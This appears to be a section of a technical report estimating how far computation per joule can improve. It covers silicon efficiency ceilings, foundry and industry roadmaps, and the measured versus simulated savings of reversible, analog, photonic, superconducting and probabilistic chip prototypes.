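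The clocked design could let an operator with limited power do more computation by running more chips at lower speed. If heat per operation falls in proportion to speed, running every chip ten times more slowly cuts the energy per operation by a factor of ten and the power per chip by a factor of 100. The same electricity supply could then run 100 times as many chips, which together would do ten times as much computation. Hardware costs would grow much faster than output, so the approach makes sense only where electricity is far scarcer than chips.

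How far this could go depends on the unresolved question about fluctuations. If every gate had to produce its own 65k of entropy to reach the reliability of the earlier example, a reversible chip with 112 gates per operation could reach at most 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J, the same as a chip that erases everything. If a shared clock can produce that entropy once for all the gates it drives, no known thermodynamic limit prevents a reversible chip from going well beyond that figure.

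## How far silicon can still go

Commercial chips do not compute reversibly, so their maximum efficiency is much lower than reversible computing might allow. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional silicon could eventually do about 200 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, give or take a factor of five. Industry projections are much lower. The contract chipmaker TSMC describes efficiency gains of about 15% a year from 2018 to 2028. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), written by engineers from chip companies and universities, projected that the energy needed to switch a gate would only halve between 2022 and 2037. The estimates differ mostly over how far wires can shrink and supply voltages can fall.

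### A model of the ceiling

The model of Ho and colleagues adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat from one transistor switch, and N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation. Each switch charges at least one wire, so N also stands for the number of wires. C is the capacitance of a wire per meter, L is its average length and V is the supply voltage. The calculation is for 4-bit arithmetic, and every parameter has a range:

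| Parameter | Range | Basis for the low end | Basis for the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Lowest earlier estimate for a reliable switch | Slightly above the highest earlier estimate |
| N | 30 to 3,000 | A bare multiplier with a tenth of its transistors switching | Ten times as many transistors, all switching |
| C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | Ten times better than today | Today's wires |
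| L | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the width of the smallest conceivable transistor | Five times the gate pitch projected for 2037 |
| V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Somewhat below the voltage of least energy | IRDS projection |

The low end of the range for N is based on the same 64-gate integer multiplier as the thermodynamic estimate. It takes 368 transistors, which Ho and colleagues round down to 300 because a circuit designed as a whole can share some parts. They base the tenfold overhead at the high end on the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes per clock cycle. If a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors per operation as the 4,800 in a simple 16-bit multiplier.

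Ho and colleagues estimated the range for L, the average wire length, from the gate pitch, which is the distance between neighboring transistor gates. They assumed that all of the H100's 700 watts go into charging wires at about 1 volt and that a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle. Under these assumptions, the average wire is 240 nanometers long, five times the 48-nanometer gate pitch of a recent manufacturing process. They kept this ratio for smaller transistors.

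A mid-range case uses the geometric mean of each range's endpoints (the square root of their product). The resulting values are Q = 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, N = 300, C = 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m, L = 49 nm and V = 0.245 V.

transistors: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

wires: 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ × 300 × 0.245² ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

Together they come to about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, or 9.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, with wires and transistors contributing almost equally.

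Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and obtained a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, half the mid-range figure. The mean is lower because the two terms add, so when one is far above its midpoint, it dominates the total and a low value for the other cannot offset it. The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction.

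For 16-bit arithmetic, the researchers divide by 16, assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. That gives a ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, about 207 times the H100's dense FP16 efficiency. Ho and colleagues summarize the room for improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold. At the 16-bit ceiling, the arithmetic for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 95 megawatt-hours, compared with 28 gigawatt-hours at 10¹² FLOP/J.

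### Headroom over current chips

Chips newer than the H100 have used up part of this headroom. The table applies the same square law to each format and uses dense speeds at rated power:

| Chip | Format | Efficiency (10¹² FLOP/J) | Model ceiling (FLOP/J) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP16 | 1.41 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207× |
| B200 | FP16 | 2.25 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130× |
| Rubin at 1,800 W | FP16 | 2.22 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130× |
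| Rubin at 1,800 W | FP8 | 9.7 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120× |
| B200 | FP4 | 9.0 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 520× |
| Rubin at 1,800 W | FP4 | 19.4 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240× |
| Rubin at 2,300 W | FP4 | 15.2 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 310× |

In FP16, the remaining headroom is about seven doublings and has not shrunk since 2024. In FP4, Rubin roughly halved the headroom. The estimates are still uncertain by a factor of five, so the B200's 130-fold headroom could be anywhere from 26-fold to 650-fold, even if the model is sound.

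FP4 appears to have more headroom than FP16 because, under the square law, the model's ceiling rises 16-fold from 16 bits to four, while the peak efficiency of real chips has risen only four- to ninefold. If the ceiling rose only in proportion to the bits saved, the 16-bit ceiling would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J and the B200's FP16 headroom would be 520-fold, the same as in FP4. The 4-bit figure is also only an approximation for FP4. It assumes a four-digit integer multiplier, which forms four times as many one-bit products as FP4 needs, but it leaves out the accumulator. These errors are in opposite directions, and the range for N is wide enough to cover both.

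### Memory and long wires

The model includes only the wires inside an arithmetic unit and largely omits the energy used to fetch data from memory. This omission matters more as arithmetic becomes more efficient. At the 4-bit ceiling, an operation takes 0.0002 picojoules. An H100 uses about 47 picojoules to read one 4-bit number from main memory, enough for roughly 220,000 such operations.

Even in the large matrix multiplication on the B200, which reuses data very well, data movement took 17.9% of the energy. If everything else became 130 times as efficient and data movement did not improve at all, the total would fall to

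0.179 + 0.821 ÷ 130 ≈ 0.185

of its present value, a gain of only 5.4-fold. This is too pessimistic, since most of that movement happens on the chip, where lower voltages and shorter wires would help. Holding only the 3.8% for reading main memory constant gives a gain of about 22-fold. Peak FLOP/J could therefore approach the model's ceiling while useful work per joule stayed far below it, unless memory improved too or programs found much more reuse.

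The ranges also depend partly on judgment. Ho and colleagues allow for a tenfold cut in wire capacitance, yet they estimate that better insulating materials could reduce it by a factor of four at most. The best of those materials are often too brittle for chip manufacturing. Capacitance per millimeter hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, and the IRDS projected no reduction for the following 15 years. The low end for L is based on gates half a nanometer wide, about the spacing of silicon's crystal lattice. The estimate of today's wire length is also rough. Using 0.7 volts instead of 1 volt doubles it, but the estimate is already too high because it counts all of the chip's power as wire energy.

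The ceiling is much lower if wires follow the roadmap. With today's capacitance, a length of 190 nanometers, a supply of 0.6 volts and the mid-range 300 switches, the wires alone take 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. The ceiling is then 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, about 12 times Rubin's FP4 efficiency instead of 240 times. Most of the model's headroom depends on wires and voltages outside the IRDS projections. Designs that switch fewer than 300 transistors per operation could recover some of the lost headroom.

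### The lowest useful voltage

The voltage range in the model changes the wire energy 36-fold by itself, so it matters a great deal how low a chip's supply can go. The absolute minimum comes from the need to tell a 1 from a 0. Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling*, give it as

minimum voltage = 2 × (kT ÷ q) × ln(1 + S ÷ 60 mV)

Here q is the charge of an electron, so kT ÷ q is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. S is the change in gate voltage that alters the current through a switched-off transistor tenfold. An ideal transistor has an S of 60 millivolts, so the formula gives a limit of 52 × ln 2, or 36 millivolts. The 180-nanometer process that Zhai and colleagues studied has an S of about 90 millivolts, which raises the limit to 48 millivolts.

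Running a processor at such a low voltage would be impractical. In the researchers' simulations, a chain of inverters (NOT gates) still worked at 48 millivolts, but the signals inside it shrank to less than 30 millivolts. With a 36-millivolt supply, an ideal transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the energy savings.

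The voltage that minimizes energy is several times higher, because of leakage. Below a transistor's threshold voltage, lowering the supply voltage slows the circuit exponentially. The transistors leak for the whole time an operation takes, so leakage energy rises while switching energy keeps falling with the square of the voltage. In a chain of 50 inverters, Zhai and colleagues found that total energy was lowest at 200 millivolts and that leakage energy overtook switching energy at 180 millivolts. Changing the threshold voltage doesn't move this optimum, since a higher threshold reduces leakage and slows the circuit by about the same factor.

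Idle gates do move it, because they leak without doing any work. The researchers fitted the formula

voltage of least energy ≈ (1.587 × ln u − 2.355) × (S ÷ 60 mV) × 26 mV

where u is 2.1 times the number of gates in the chain, divided by the fraction that switch in each cycle. For 50 inverters that all switch, it gives about 200 millivolts. If only a tenth switch, a common figure for real chips, it gives about 340 millivolts in the same process and 230 with ideal transistors.

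The ceiling model treats leakage inconsistently. Ho and colleagues leave it out after calculating that it would be negligible at the H100's speed, but about 39% of their voltage range, on the logarithmic scale they sample from, lies below 0.2 volts, where circuits are slow enough for leakage to matter. Raising the bottom of the range to 0.2 volts lowers the mid-range ceiling by about a third, to 6.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

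Manufacturing variation keeps real supply voltages higher still. Gonzalez, Gordon and Horowitz (1997), in *Supply and Threshold Voltage Scaling for Low Power CMOS*, looked for the supply voltage that minimizes the product of energy and delay, a measure that penalizes slow circuits. If every transistor were identical, it would be 250 millivolts, with a threshold voltage of 120 millivolts. But temperature shifts the threshold by about 60 millivolts, and random differences between transistors add up to about 100 more. Because a manufacturer has to guarantee the speed of its slowest chips and the power draw of its leakiest ones, the product of energy and delay it can guarantee at 250 millivolts is about four times as high as it would be without variation. Above 1 volt, the increase is modest.

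Ho and colleagues also cite an argument that a practical supply voltage must be at least 0.5 volts, with 0.2 volts needed to keep leakage low and another 0.3 to drive enough current. Chips now use about 0.7 volts, and Lammers reports in Semiconductor Digest that the transistors in TSMC's N2 process perform especially well below 0.6 volts.

| Supply voltage | What it represents | Switching energy (0.7 V = 1) |
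|---|---|---|
| 0.7 V | Present chips | 1 |
| 0.6 V | IRDS projection | 0.73 |
| 0.5 V | Practical minimum for leakage and speed | 0.51 |
| 0.2 V | Least energy in a busy circuit | 0.08 |
| 0.1 V | Low end of the ceiling model | 0.02 |
| 0.036 V | Limit for an ideal transistor | 0.003 |

Only a move toward 0.2 volts would bring a gain of ten times or more. Frank and Edwards (2023) modeled such a move in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*. In their model, conventional circuits at their best voltage, about half the threshold voltage, did up to 25 times as much switching as circuits at standard voltages using the same power. But a chip reaches the full gain only when it runs very slowly, on roughly a hundredth of a watt, so using the H100's 700 watts this way would take about 70,000 chips.

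### Foundry and industry roadmaps

Published roadmaps show how much of the headroom manufacturers expect to reach soon. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* reports on a slide in which each major generation of TSMC's main processes uses about 30% less power than the one before, at equal speed and complexity. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives figures for the next steps. N2 entered production in 2025, N2P is an improved version of it, and A16 and A14 are its successors.

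| Step | Years | Power saved at the same speed | Efficiency gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to A14 | 2018–2028 | 76% | 4.2× | 15% |
| N7 to N2 | 2018–2025 | 67% | 3.1× | 17% |
| N2 to A14 | 2025–2028 | 25–30% | 1.33–1.43× | 10–13% |
| N2P to A16 | Production in 2027 | 15–20% | 1.18–1.25× | 8–12%, counted from N2 in 2025 |

The N2 row follows from the 4.2-fold total and the 27% saving TSMC now gives for A14. TSMC designed A16 for AI chips and plans to follow it with A12 in 2029 (TSMC, 2026). It has published no power figures for A12, but Tom's Hardware expects a gain over A16 similar to A14's gain over N2. That would bring the rate of improvement for AI chips to 12–16% a year from 2025 to 2029.

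Manufacturing at this pace would sustain a good part of past growth, but not all of it:

| Source of growth | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| IRDS 2022, energy per gate switch | 5% | 1.6× |
| TSMC, N7 to A14 | 15% | 4.2× |
| FP16 on NVIDIA GPUs, V100 to B200 | 27% | 11× |
| Leading AI chips, as Epoch AI measures them | 40% | 29× |

On a logarithmic scale, 15% a year is about 60% of the growth rate of FP16 efficiency after matrix units were introduced (27% a year), and a little over 40% of Epoch AI's rate. To sustain 27%, designers would have to add about 10% a year through better circuits and less wasted work. TSMC's percentages are best treated as upper estimates for a GPU, because they hold only if the designer uses the whole improvement to lower power and none to raise speed, and they exclude main memory.

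The IRDS forecast for energy is far more pessimistic. IEEE's *More Moore* (2020), the roadmap's chapter on digital chips, targets at least 30% less energy per switch in each generation but projects an average reduction of only 11% per generation from 2020 to 2034. Over five generations, that makes a 1.8-fold gain in 14 years, or about 4% a year. The chapter attributes the shortfall to slower reductions in both voltage and capacitance. As a transistor shrinks, a larger share of its capacitance comes from the contacts and wires around it, which do not shrink as well. The only remedy the chapter lists for 2026 to 2034 is transistors that turn off more sharply than ordinary ones can, which it expects to supplement standard CMOS rather than replace it.

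The IRDS figures give the energy of one switch in a standard circuit, while TSMC's compare whole designs at the same speed. In TSMC's comparison, a process with faster transistors can save power by running at a lower voltage, and changes in layout help too. Even so, a company selling a process has reason to choose a favorable test design, and the true rate of improvement for AI chips is probably between 5% and 15% a year. Hiramoto and Wakabayashi, in *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology*, plot measured devices together with the 2024 IRDS projections and also find that gains in energy per switch have slowed.

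Frank and Edwards estimate from the 2022 roadmap that energy per switch can fall by about a factor of two by 2037 and perhaps by another factor of four before thermal noise makes transistors unreliable, for a total factor of eight. The limit is this close because a working gate uses 30–40 times as much energy as the transistor channels inside it, due to wires, contacts and the other gates it must drive. The channels therefore reach the noise limit while the whole gate still uses tens of thousands of kT.

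The disagreement with Ho and colleagues is almost entirely about this overhead. Frank and Edwards expect the energy of a typical logic signal to level off at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules around 2030. In the mid-range case of the ceiling model, each switch uses 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, including the wire, which is more than 500 times less. At 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per switch, a chip that needs 300 switches per operation would reach only 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, slightly less than Rubin already does in FP4.

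The eightfold figure is a reasonable limit for the present kind of gate, but it is too low as a limit on computation per watt because it leaves out savings from using fewer gates. Frank and Edwards' own history shows that these savings can be large. Operations per joule rose about 41,600-fold between ASCI Red, the leading supercomputer of 1997, and Frontier, the leading one of 2022. Better devices contributed a factor of 200 and better architecture a factor of 208. If devices improved at TSMC's 15% a year from 2022, they would reach the eightfold limit around 2037.

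### Backside power and stacked transistors

The largest changes on the roadmaps are to where a chip's parts sit. Chips have traditionally carried their power lines and signal wires in the same layers above the transistors. Backside power delivery moves the power lines underneath, where they can be thicker and lose less voltage, and leaves more room for signal wires above. A16 is essentially N2P with this change, so the 15–20% saving between the two is roughly the effect of backside power delivery. According to Wccftech, Intel already uses the technique in its 18A process for laptop processors. Each manufacturer can make this gain only once, and it equals a little more than one year of growth at TSMC's average rate.

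Stacked transistors, or CFETs, come later. A CFET stacks the two types of transistor in a CMOS gate, which now sit side by side. Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC's first CFET inverter built as a single structure has a gate pitch of 48 nanometers, about the same as in current production. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports that imec, a research organization that works with the leading chipmakers, considers CFETs a candidate for production from about 2033.

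The same roadmap gives the dimensions of the standard cells from which designers build circuits:

| Process | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Pitch × height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,300 nm² |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,200 nm² |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,100 nm² |
| A7, possibly with CFETs | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,400 nm² |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,700 nm² |
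| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 2,000 nm² |

Imec gives no figures for energy savings, but the reduction in circuit area allows a rough estimate. Circuits in A3 would take up about 3.2 times less area than in N2, so wires between neighboring cells would be about 1.8 times shorter. If capacitance per millimeter and voltage stay the same, the energy needed to charge those wires would also fall by a factor of about 1.8, or 4–5% a year until 2038. This is close to the IRDS projection of a twofold gain by 2037 and suggests that stacking mainly keeps a slow trend going.

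Stacking increases the amount of circuitry on a chip more than it improves energy efficiency, so heat becomes the main obstacle. Imec expects heat per unit of area to rise in proportion to the number of transistors. Frank and Edwards calculate from the 2022 IRDS that, for a GPU of fixed size, running all the extra circuits at full speed would raise power from 700 watts to about 5,600. Holding power constant would mean slowing the clock about sevenfold, from 3.18 GHz to 0.44 GHz, and total output would only double. For an operator with a fixed electricity supply, the extra transistors are useful only to the extent that each operation takes less energy.

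### The record of earlier forecasts

Engineers have often predicted that silicon was close to a limit. The least accurate of these predictions were early-2000s projections, from the predecessor of the IRDS, that leakage power would exceed switching power. They extrapolated a real trend, in which leakage had grown from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometer features to about 10% at 100 nanometers. If each of an H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 nanoamperes, a figure Ho and colleagues cite for older designs, the chip would lose 520 watts to leakage.

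After designers stopped lowering the threshold voltage, they also changed the transistor's shape. In a FinFET, which Intel introduced in 2011, the gate wraps around three sides of a raised strip of silicon and shuts off the current much more completely. Intel's researchers say FinFETs cut power by about half at the same performance (republished by StatNano, 2022). At the lowest leakage that Ho and colleagues cite for a FinFET of about 10 nanometers, the H100's transistors would leak 0.01 watts in total. That seems too low for fast chips in general, since Frank and Edwards, using the IRDS figures, had to leave space between gates in their low-power designs to keep leakage down to 10%.

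Forecasts about voltage were more accurate. Gonzalez and colleagues predicted in 1997 that variation between transistors would prevent a drastic fall in supply voltage. They still expected it to fall in step with transistor size, but it fell less than that. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* traces the drop from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 around 2005. In the two decades since, voltage has fallen only to about 0.7 volts.

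The National Research Council warned in 2011 that chips with many cores would reach a limit on total power "within a few years". Power did become the constraint, but performance kept growing because computation per watt continued to rise and manufacturers raised the power limit, from 300 watts for NVIDIA's leading GPU in 2016 to 1,800 or more in 2026. Frank estimated in 2005, as cited by Ho and colleagues, that the technology of that time could achieve at most about 10 billion FP64 operations per joule. The Frontier supercomputer achieved 52 billion in 2022. As a lasting limit, Frank's figure would have been too low by at least a factor of five, but Frontier does not refute his estimate, because it concerned 2005 technology and came without an uncertainty range.

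Predictions about the end of shrinking have slipped repeatedly. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported a forecast from an IRDS paper that the gaps between gates and wires would stop shrinking around 2024. The 2020 IRDS edition moved the slowdown to about 2028 and the end of flat scaling to 2031, and imec now expects gate pitch to stall in 2030. The gate pitch at which shrinking is expected to stop has changed much less than the date. The IRDS put it at 38 nanometers in 2020, and imec projects 42 nanometers in 2030 and 39 in 2038. A transistor needs a minimum width for its gate and electrical contacts, and engineers seem to have understood this obstacle better than they could predict when manufacturers would reach it.

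Short-range targets have been more reliable. TSMC (2025) announced that A14 would use up to 30% less power than N2, and the later figure of 27% is within the 25–30% range it gave at about the time of the announcement, though A14 has yet to enter production. Volume production of A16, however, slipped from 2026 to 2027. The IRDS projection of 11% less energy per generation already looks low next to TSMC's 30%, even allowing for the different measures. Earlier forecasts of limits have also mostly been too pessimistic, which is a reason to treat the IRDS figure of a twofold gain by 2037 as cautious. It is a weaker reason to think the 200-fold ceiling is too low, because the old forecasts were exceeded through new transistor shapes and designs, while much of that ceiling depends on wire capacitance, which has barely changed.

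## Prototypes beyond conventional silicon logic

Several groups have built devices that avoid one or more limits of ordinary CMOS gates, but the measured energy savings are far smaller than the simulated ones. The gap is widest for reversible chips, with simulated savings of up to 5,000-fold and a best measured saving of less than twofold. Most of the figures come from small circuits or simulations. Measurements of complete systems are the strongest evidence, because only they include the memory, signal conversion and power supply that a working machine needs.

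### How a large saving shrinks

Most of these devices improve only the arithmetic. Suppose a new device makes arithmetic 100 times as efficient, in a system where arithmetic takes 30% of the energy. The same work then takes

0.70 + 0.30 ÷ 100 = 0.703

of the original energy, a gain of only 1.42-fold. Arithmetic that used no energy at all would bring the gain to 1.43. The 30% is realistic for a whole data center. An H100's matrix units use about 73% of the chip's rated power at their peak, and GPUs use about 41% of facility power, which together make 30%. The example is slightly harsh, because cooler chips also need less cooling. If building overhead fell in proportion, the gain would be about 1.7-fold.

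| Share of energy used by arithmetic | Gain if arithmetic improves 2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 73% | 1.6× | 2.9× | 3.6× |
| 95% | 1.9× | 6.9× | 17× |

### Reversible and adiabatic chips

Ordinary gates waste energy by switching abruptly. Adiabatic circuits instead raise the supply voltage gradually, so that the voltage on the wire keeps up with it. If the rise takes a time T, much longer than RC, and the transistor has resistance R, the heat is

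energy = (RC ÷ T) × CV²

compared with ½CV² for an abrupt switch. A rise lasting 20 times RC cuts the heat to a tenth. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply. A resonator, in which energy swings back and forth between an inductor and a capacitor, can provide the rising and falling voltage and store the returned energy.

*RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026) adds two terms to the formula, a fixed loss per cycle and a leakage loss that grows with T. Slowing the circuit therefore saves energy only until leakage equals the resistive loss. Thornton also gives a practical reason to use reversible logic, besides its exemption from the Landauer limit. Charge can return to the supply only along a path that depends on the value the gate holds. If the circuit has erased the information that opens this path, the gate dumps its whole charge and loses roughly a million times the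 Landauer limit.

The best measured result comes from Ice River, a test chip from the London startup Vaire Computing that combines reversible logic with an on-chip resonator. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, based on an EE Times article, gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a capacitor array, at 500 MHz in a 22-nanometer process. If the factor is the ratio of ordinary to adiabatic energy, the capacitor array saved 44% and the adder saved 29%, which is close to the Science News figure.

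These measurements come from a small circuit. Clarke reported in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that Vaire's simulations had shown a 50% saving before the chip arrived. Vaire told Clarke that it had kept the logic simple and unoptimized to concentrate on the resonator. Quantum Zeitgeist describes the baseline as a square-wave driver, which suggests that Vaire may have compared two ways of powering the same circuit. Thornton estimates that adiabatic designs need about twice as many devices as conventional ones, so the saving over a well-designed ordinary adder could be smaller or even negative. In May 2025, Kahn reported in Fortune that nobody had independently verified the company's claim that it could halve the electricity used by many computations.

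Simulations on a newer process show where the savings go. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, simulated adiabatic gates in a TSMC process:

| Simulated circuit | Largest energy saving over CMOS | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer or NOT gate | 5.2× | 100 MHz |
| AND gate | 3.7× | 100 MHz |
| Two-bit multiplier | 4.9× | 100 MHz |
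| Four-bit comparator | 2.1× | 500 MHz |

The comparison assumes that every conventional gate switches in every cycle. Adiabatic gates charge and discharge every cycle, but in a typical conventional chip only about a tenth of the gates switch in each cycle. At that rate, the 5.2-fold advantage becomes an almost twofold disadvantage. Gates in arithmetic units switch more often than average, so these units are the best place to use adiabatic gates. The savings were also largest at 0.9 to 1 volt, whereas present chips run at about 0.7 volts.

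The figures leave out the oscillator that powers the gates. Łukowski and colleagues report its consumption separately, as 1.34 milliwatts at 0.9 volts and about 3 GHz. It can drive around 256 gates on each of its four phases with little distortion. Divided among 1,024 gates, its own consumption comes to

1.34 × 10⁻³ W ÷ (3 × 10⁹ × 1,024) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ J per gate per cycle

That is twice the energy that Frank and Edwards expect a typical conventional logic signal to take around 2030, so a better resonator is essential. A resonator with quality factor Q loses a fraction 2π ÷ Q of its energy in each cycle. The inductors in this design have a Q of 20, which gives a loss of 31%. Frank and Edwards describe a resonator from Sandia National Laboratories with a simulated Q of about 3,000, or a loss of 0.2%, but the simulation included only a simple model of the attached chip.

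Sandia also reports the largest savings. *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, in Sandia News, describes simulated circuits in a 350-nanometer process that use as little as 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per device per cycle, compared with more than 10⁻¹⁴ for conventional CMOS. This is a 5,000-fold saving, but over a very old technology. Sandia has built a 720-stage shift register in a 180-nanometer process, but the article describes it as still in testing and gives no measured energy.

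Frank and Edwards modeled the gain on modern processes and found that it could reach 21-fold at standard voltages and 104-fold at optimized ones. The 21-fold gain requires running a chip at 0.18 watts per square centimeter, about 1/270 of an A100's rated power per unit area. eeNews Europe reports that Vaire is aiming for a 4,000-fold gain. Michael Frank, who led the Sandia work and has since joined Vaire, wrote in an online comment as mikepfrank that this number comes from analysis, supported by circuit simulations.

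An operator can make up for the lower speed of reversible chips by using more of them. FirstPrinciples, which interviewed Vaire's cofounder Hannah Earley, estimates that twice as many chips at half the clock speed would do the same work using half the electricity. But each additional chip needs memory and network links that do not recover their energy.

### Analog computing inside memory

Analog chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. When the chip applies inputs as voltages to the rows of a grid of cells, each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents in each column add up. The grid therefore multiplies a whole matrix by a list of inputs in one step, without fetching any weights. This avoids the weight reads that use nearly all the energy when conventional chips generate text for few users.

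A converter then has to turn the column currents back into digital numbers. Suppose that each column has 256 cells, so one conversion covers 512 operations. If an 8-bit conversion takes 2 picojoules, it adds only 0.004 picojoules per operation. But when electrical noise limits a converter's precision, each additional bit takes about four times the energy, because halving the noise requires a capacitor four times as large. A 12-bit conversion would take 512 picojoules, or 1 picojoule per operation, about twice the energy of an FP16 operation in the H100's matrix units. An exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers needs up to 24 bits, so analog chips depend on models that tolerate coarse results.

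IBM's 64-core analog chip, described in Nature Electronics in 2023, is among the best measured examples. It performed up to 9.8 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule, including the energy used by its converters. That is about the same as Rubin's peak FP8 efficiency, even though IBM's chip was made in a much older 14-nanometer process, which is a good sign for the approach. But the chip holds only about 4 million weights, so a model with 8 billion would need roughly 1,900 chips, and the efficiency figure covers only matrix multiplication, not the energy used to move data between chips.

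Larger reported gains come from comparisons with weaker baselines or from single devices. *ASSERT* (2026) cites an in-memory design with more than 100 times the energy efficiency of NVIDIA's RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. *ASSERT* itself addresses the persistent errors of analog hardware, which build up as an image generator runs the same imperfect cells at every step. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) set a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per operation for hardware beyond digital CMOS. They place one analog scheme within that range, but only for single devices.

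Their baseline for present systems, 10 to 100 picojoules per operation, is far above datasheet figures. Rubin's peak efficiency at its lower power setting works out to 52 femtojoules per FP4 operation, so by that measure a digital chip is already within the target range.

Analog memory also suits only numbers that stay fixed, because many types of memory cell are slow to rewrite and wear out. The KV cache, often the largest use of energy with long contexts, therefore has to stay in ordinary memory.

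### Photonic processors

A photonic processor represents numbers by the brightness or phase of light. Optical components multiply the numbers as the light passes through them, and a detector adds the results. The light loses little energy, but lasers, modulators and converters between digital and optical signals need power. A grid with N inputs and N outputs does N² multiplications for about 2N conversions, so larger grids use less conversion energy per multiplication. But the optical components are much larger than transistors, and each one absorbs some of the light.

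Lightmatter published measurements of a complete photonic processor in Nature in 2025. The processor ran standard image and language models at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. This is 8.2 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, slightly above the A100's dense FP16 figure and a little more than half of the H100's. Accuracy was close to that of digital chips, so the experiment showed that photonic arithmetic can run real models, though without an energy advantage. Gaining one would require reducing the energy used to convert signals, since making the light more efficient would barely change the total.

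### Superconducting logic

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance. Their switches, called Josephson junctions, pass magnetic flux in fixed units of 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers. Each switching event releases energy roughly equal to one unit of flux times the junction's current. At a typical current of 0.1 milliamperes, this is 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, a thousandth of the energy that Frank and Edwards project for a conventional logic signal.

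Refrigeration cancels most of the thousandfold advantage. At 4 kelvin, even a perfect refrigerator raises total consumption to 75 times the chip's own, which reduces the advantage to about 13-fold. Large real plants raise it to around 300 times, which reduces the advantage to about threefold.

*Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a memory device that stores a bit in a single superconducting whirlpool of current. Flipping the bit takes an estimated five times the minimum energy physics allows, and the device has a claimed million-fold advantage over present chips. The same refrigeration factor of 300 would still leave an advantage of about 3,300-fold, but this figure is for one bit and excludes the wiring and control circuits of a working memory.

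Superconducting parts can also recycle energy. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) calculates that its design would recycle about 29/30 of the energy entering the logic. Kinetic inductors are usually superconducting. If the whole circuit had to run at 4 kelvin, ideal refrigeration would raise the total energy use to 75 times the thirtieth that is lost, or 2.5 times the energy that entered the logic. The design would then beat room-temperature CMOS only if its signals were also much smaller.

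Memory is a further obstacle for AI, because large models need hundreds of gigabytes and superconducting memory is far less dense than DRAM. Storing the weights outside the refrigerator would require constantly streaming data in through cables that also let in heat.

### Probabilistic and thermodynamic chips

Conventional chips spend energy keeping random noise from changing their bits. Probabilistic chips use random bits, or p-bits, instead. Each p-bit adds up the weighted states of its neighbors and becomes 0 or 1 at random, with odds that depend on the sum. After many updates, the network produces samples from a probability distribution that the weights define. Such sampling suits models that generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

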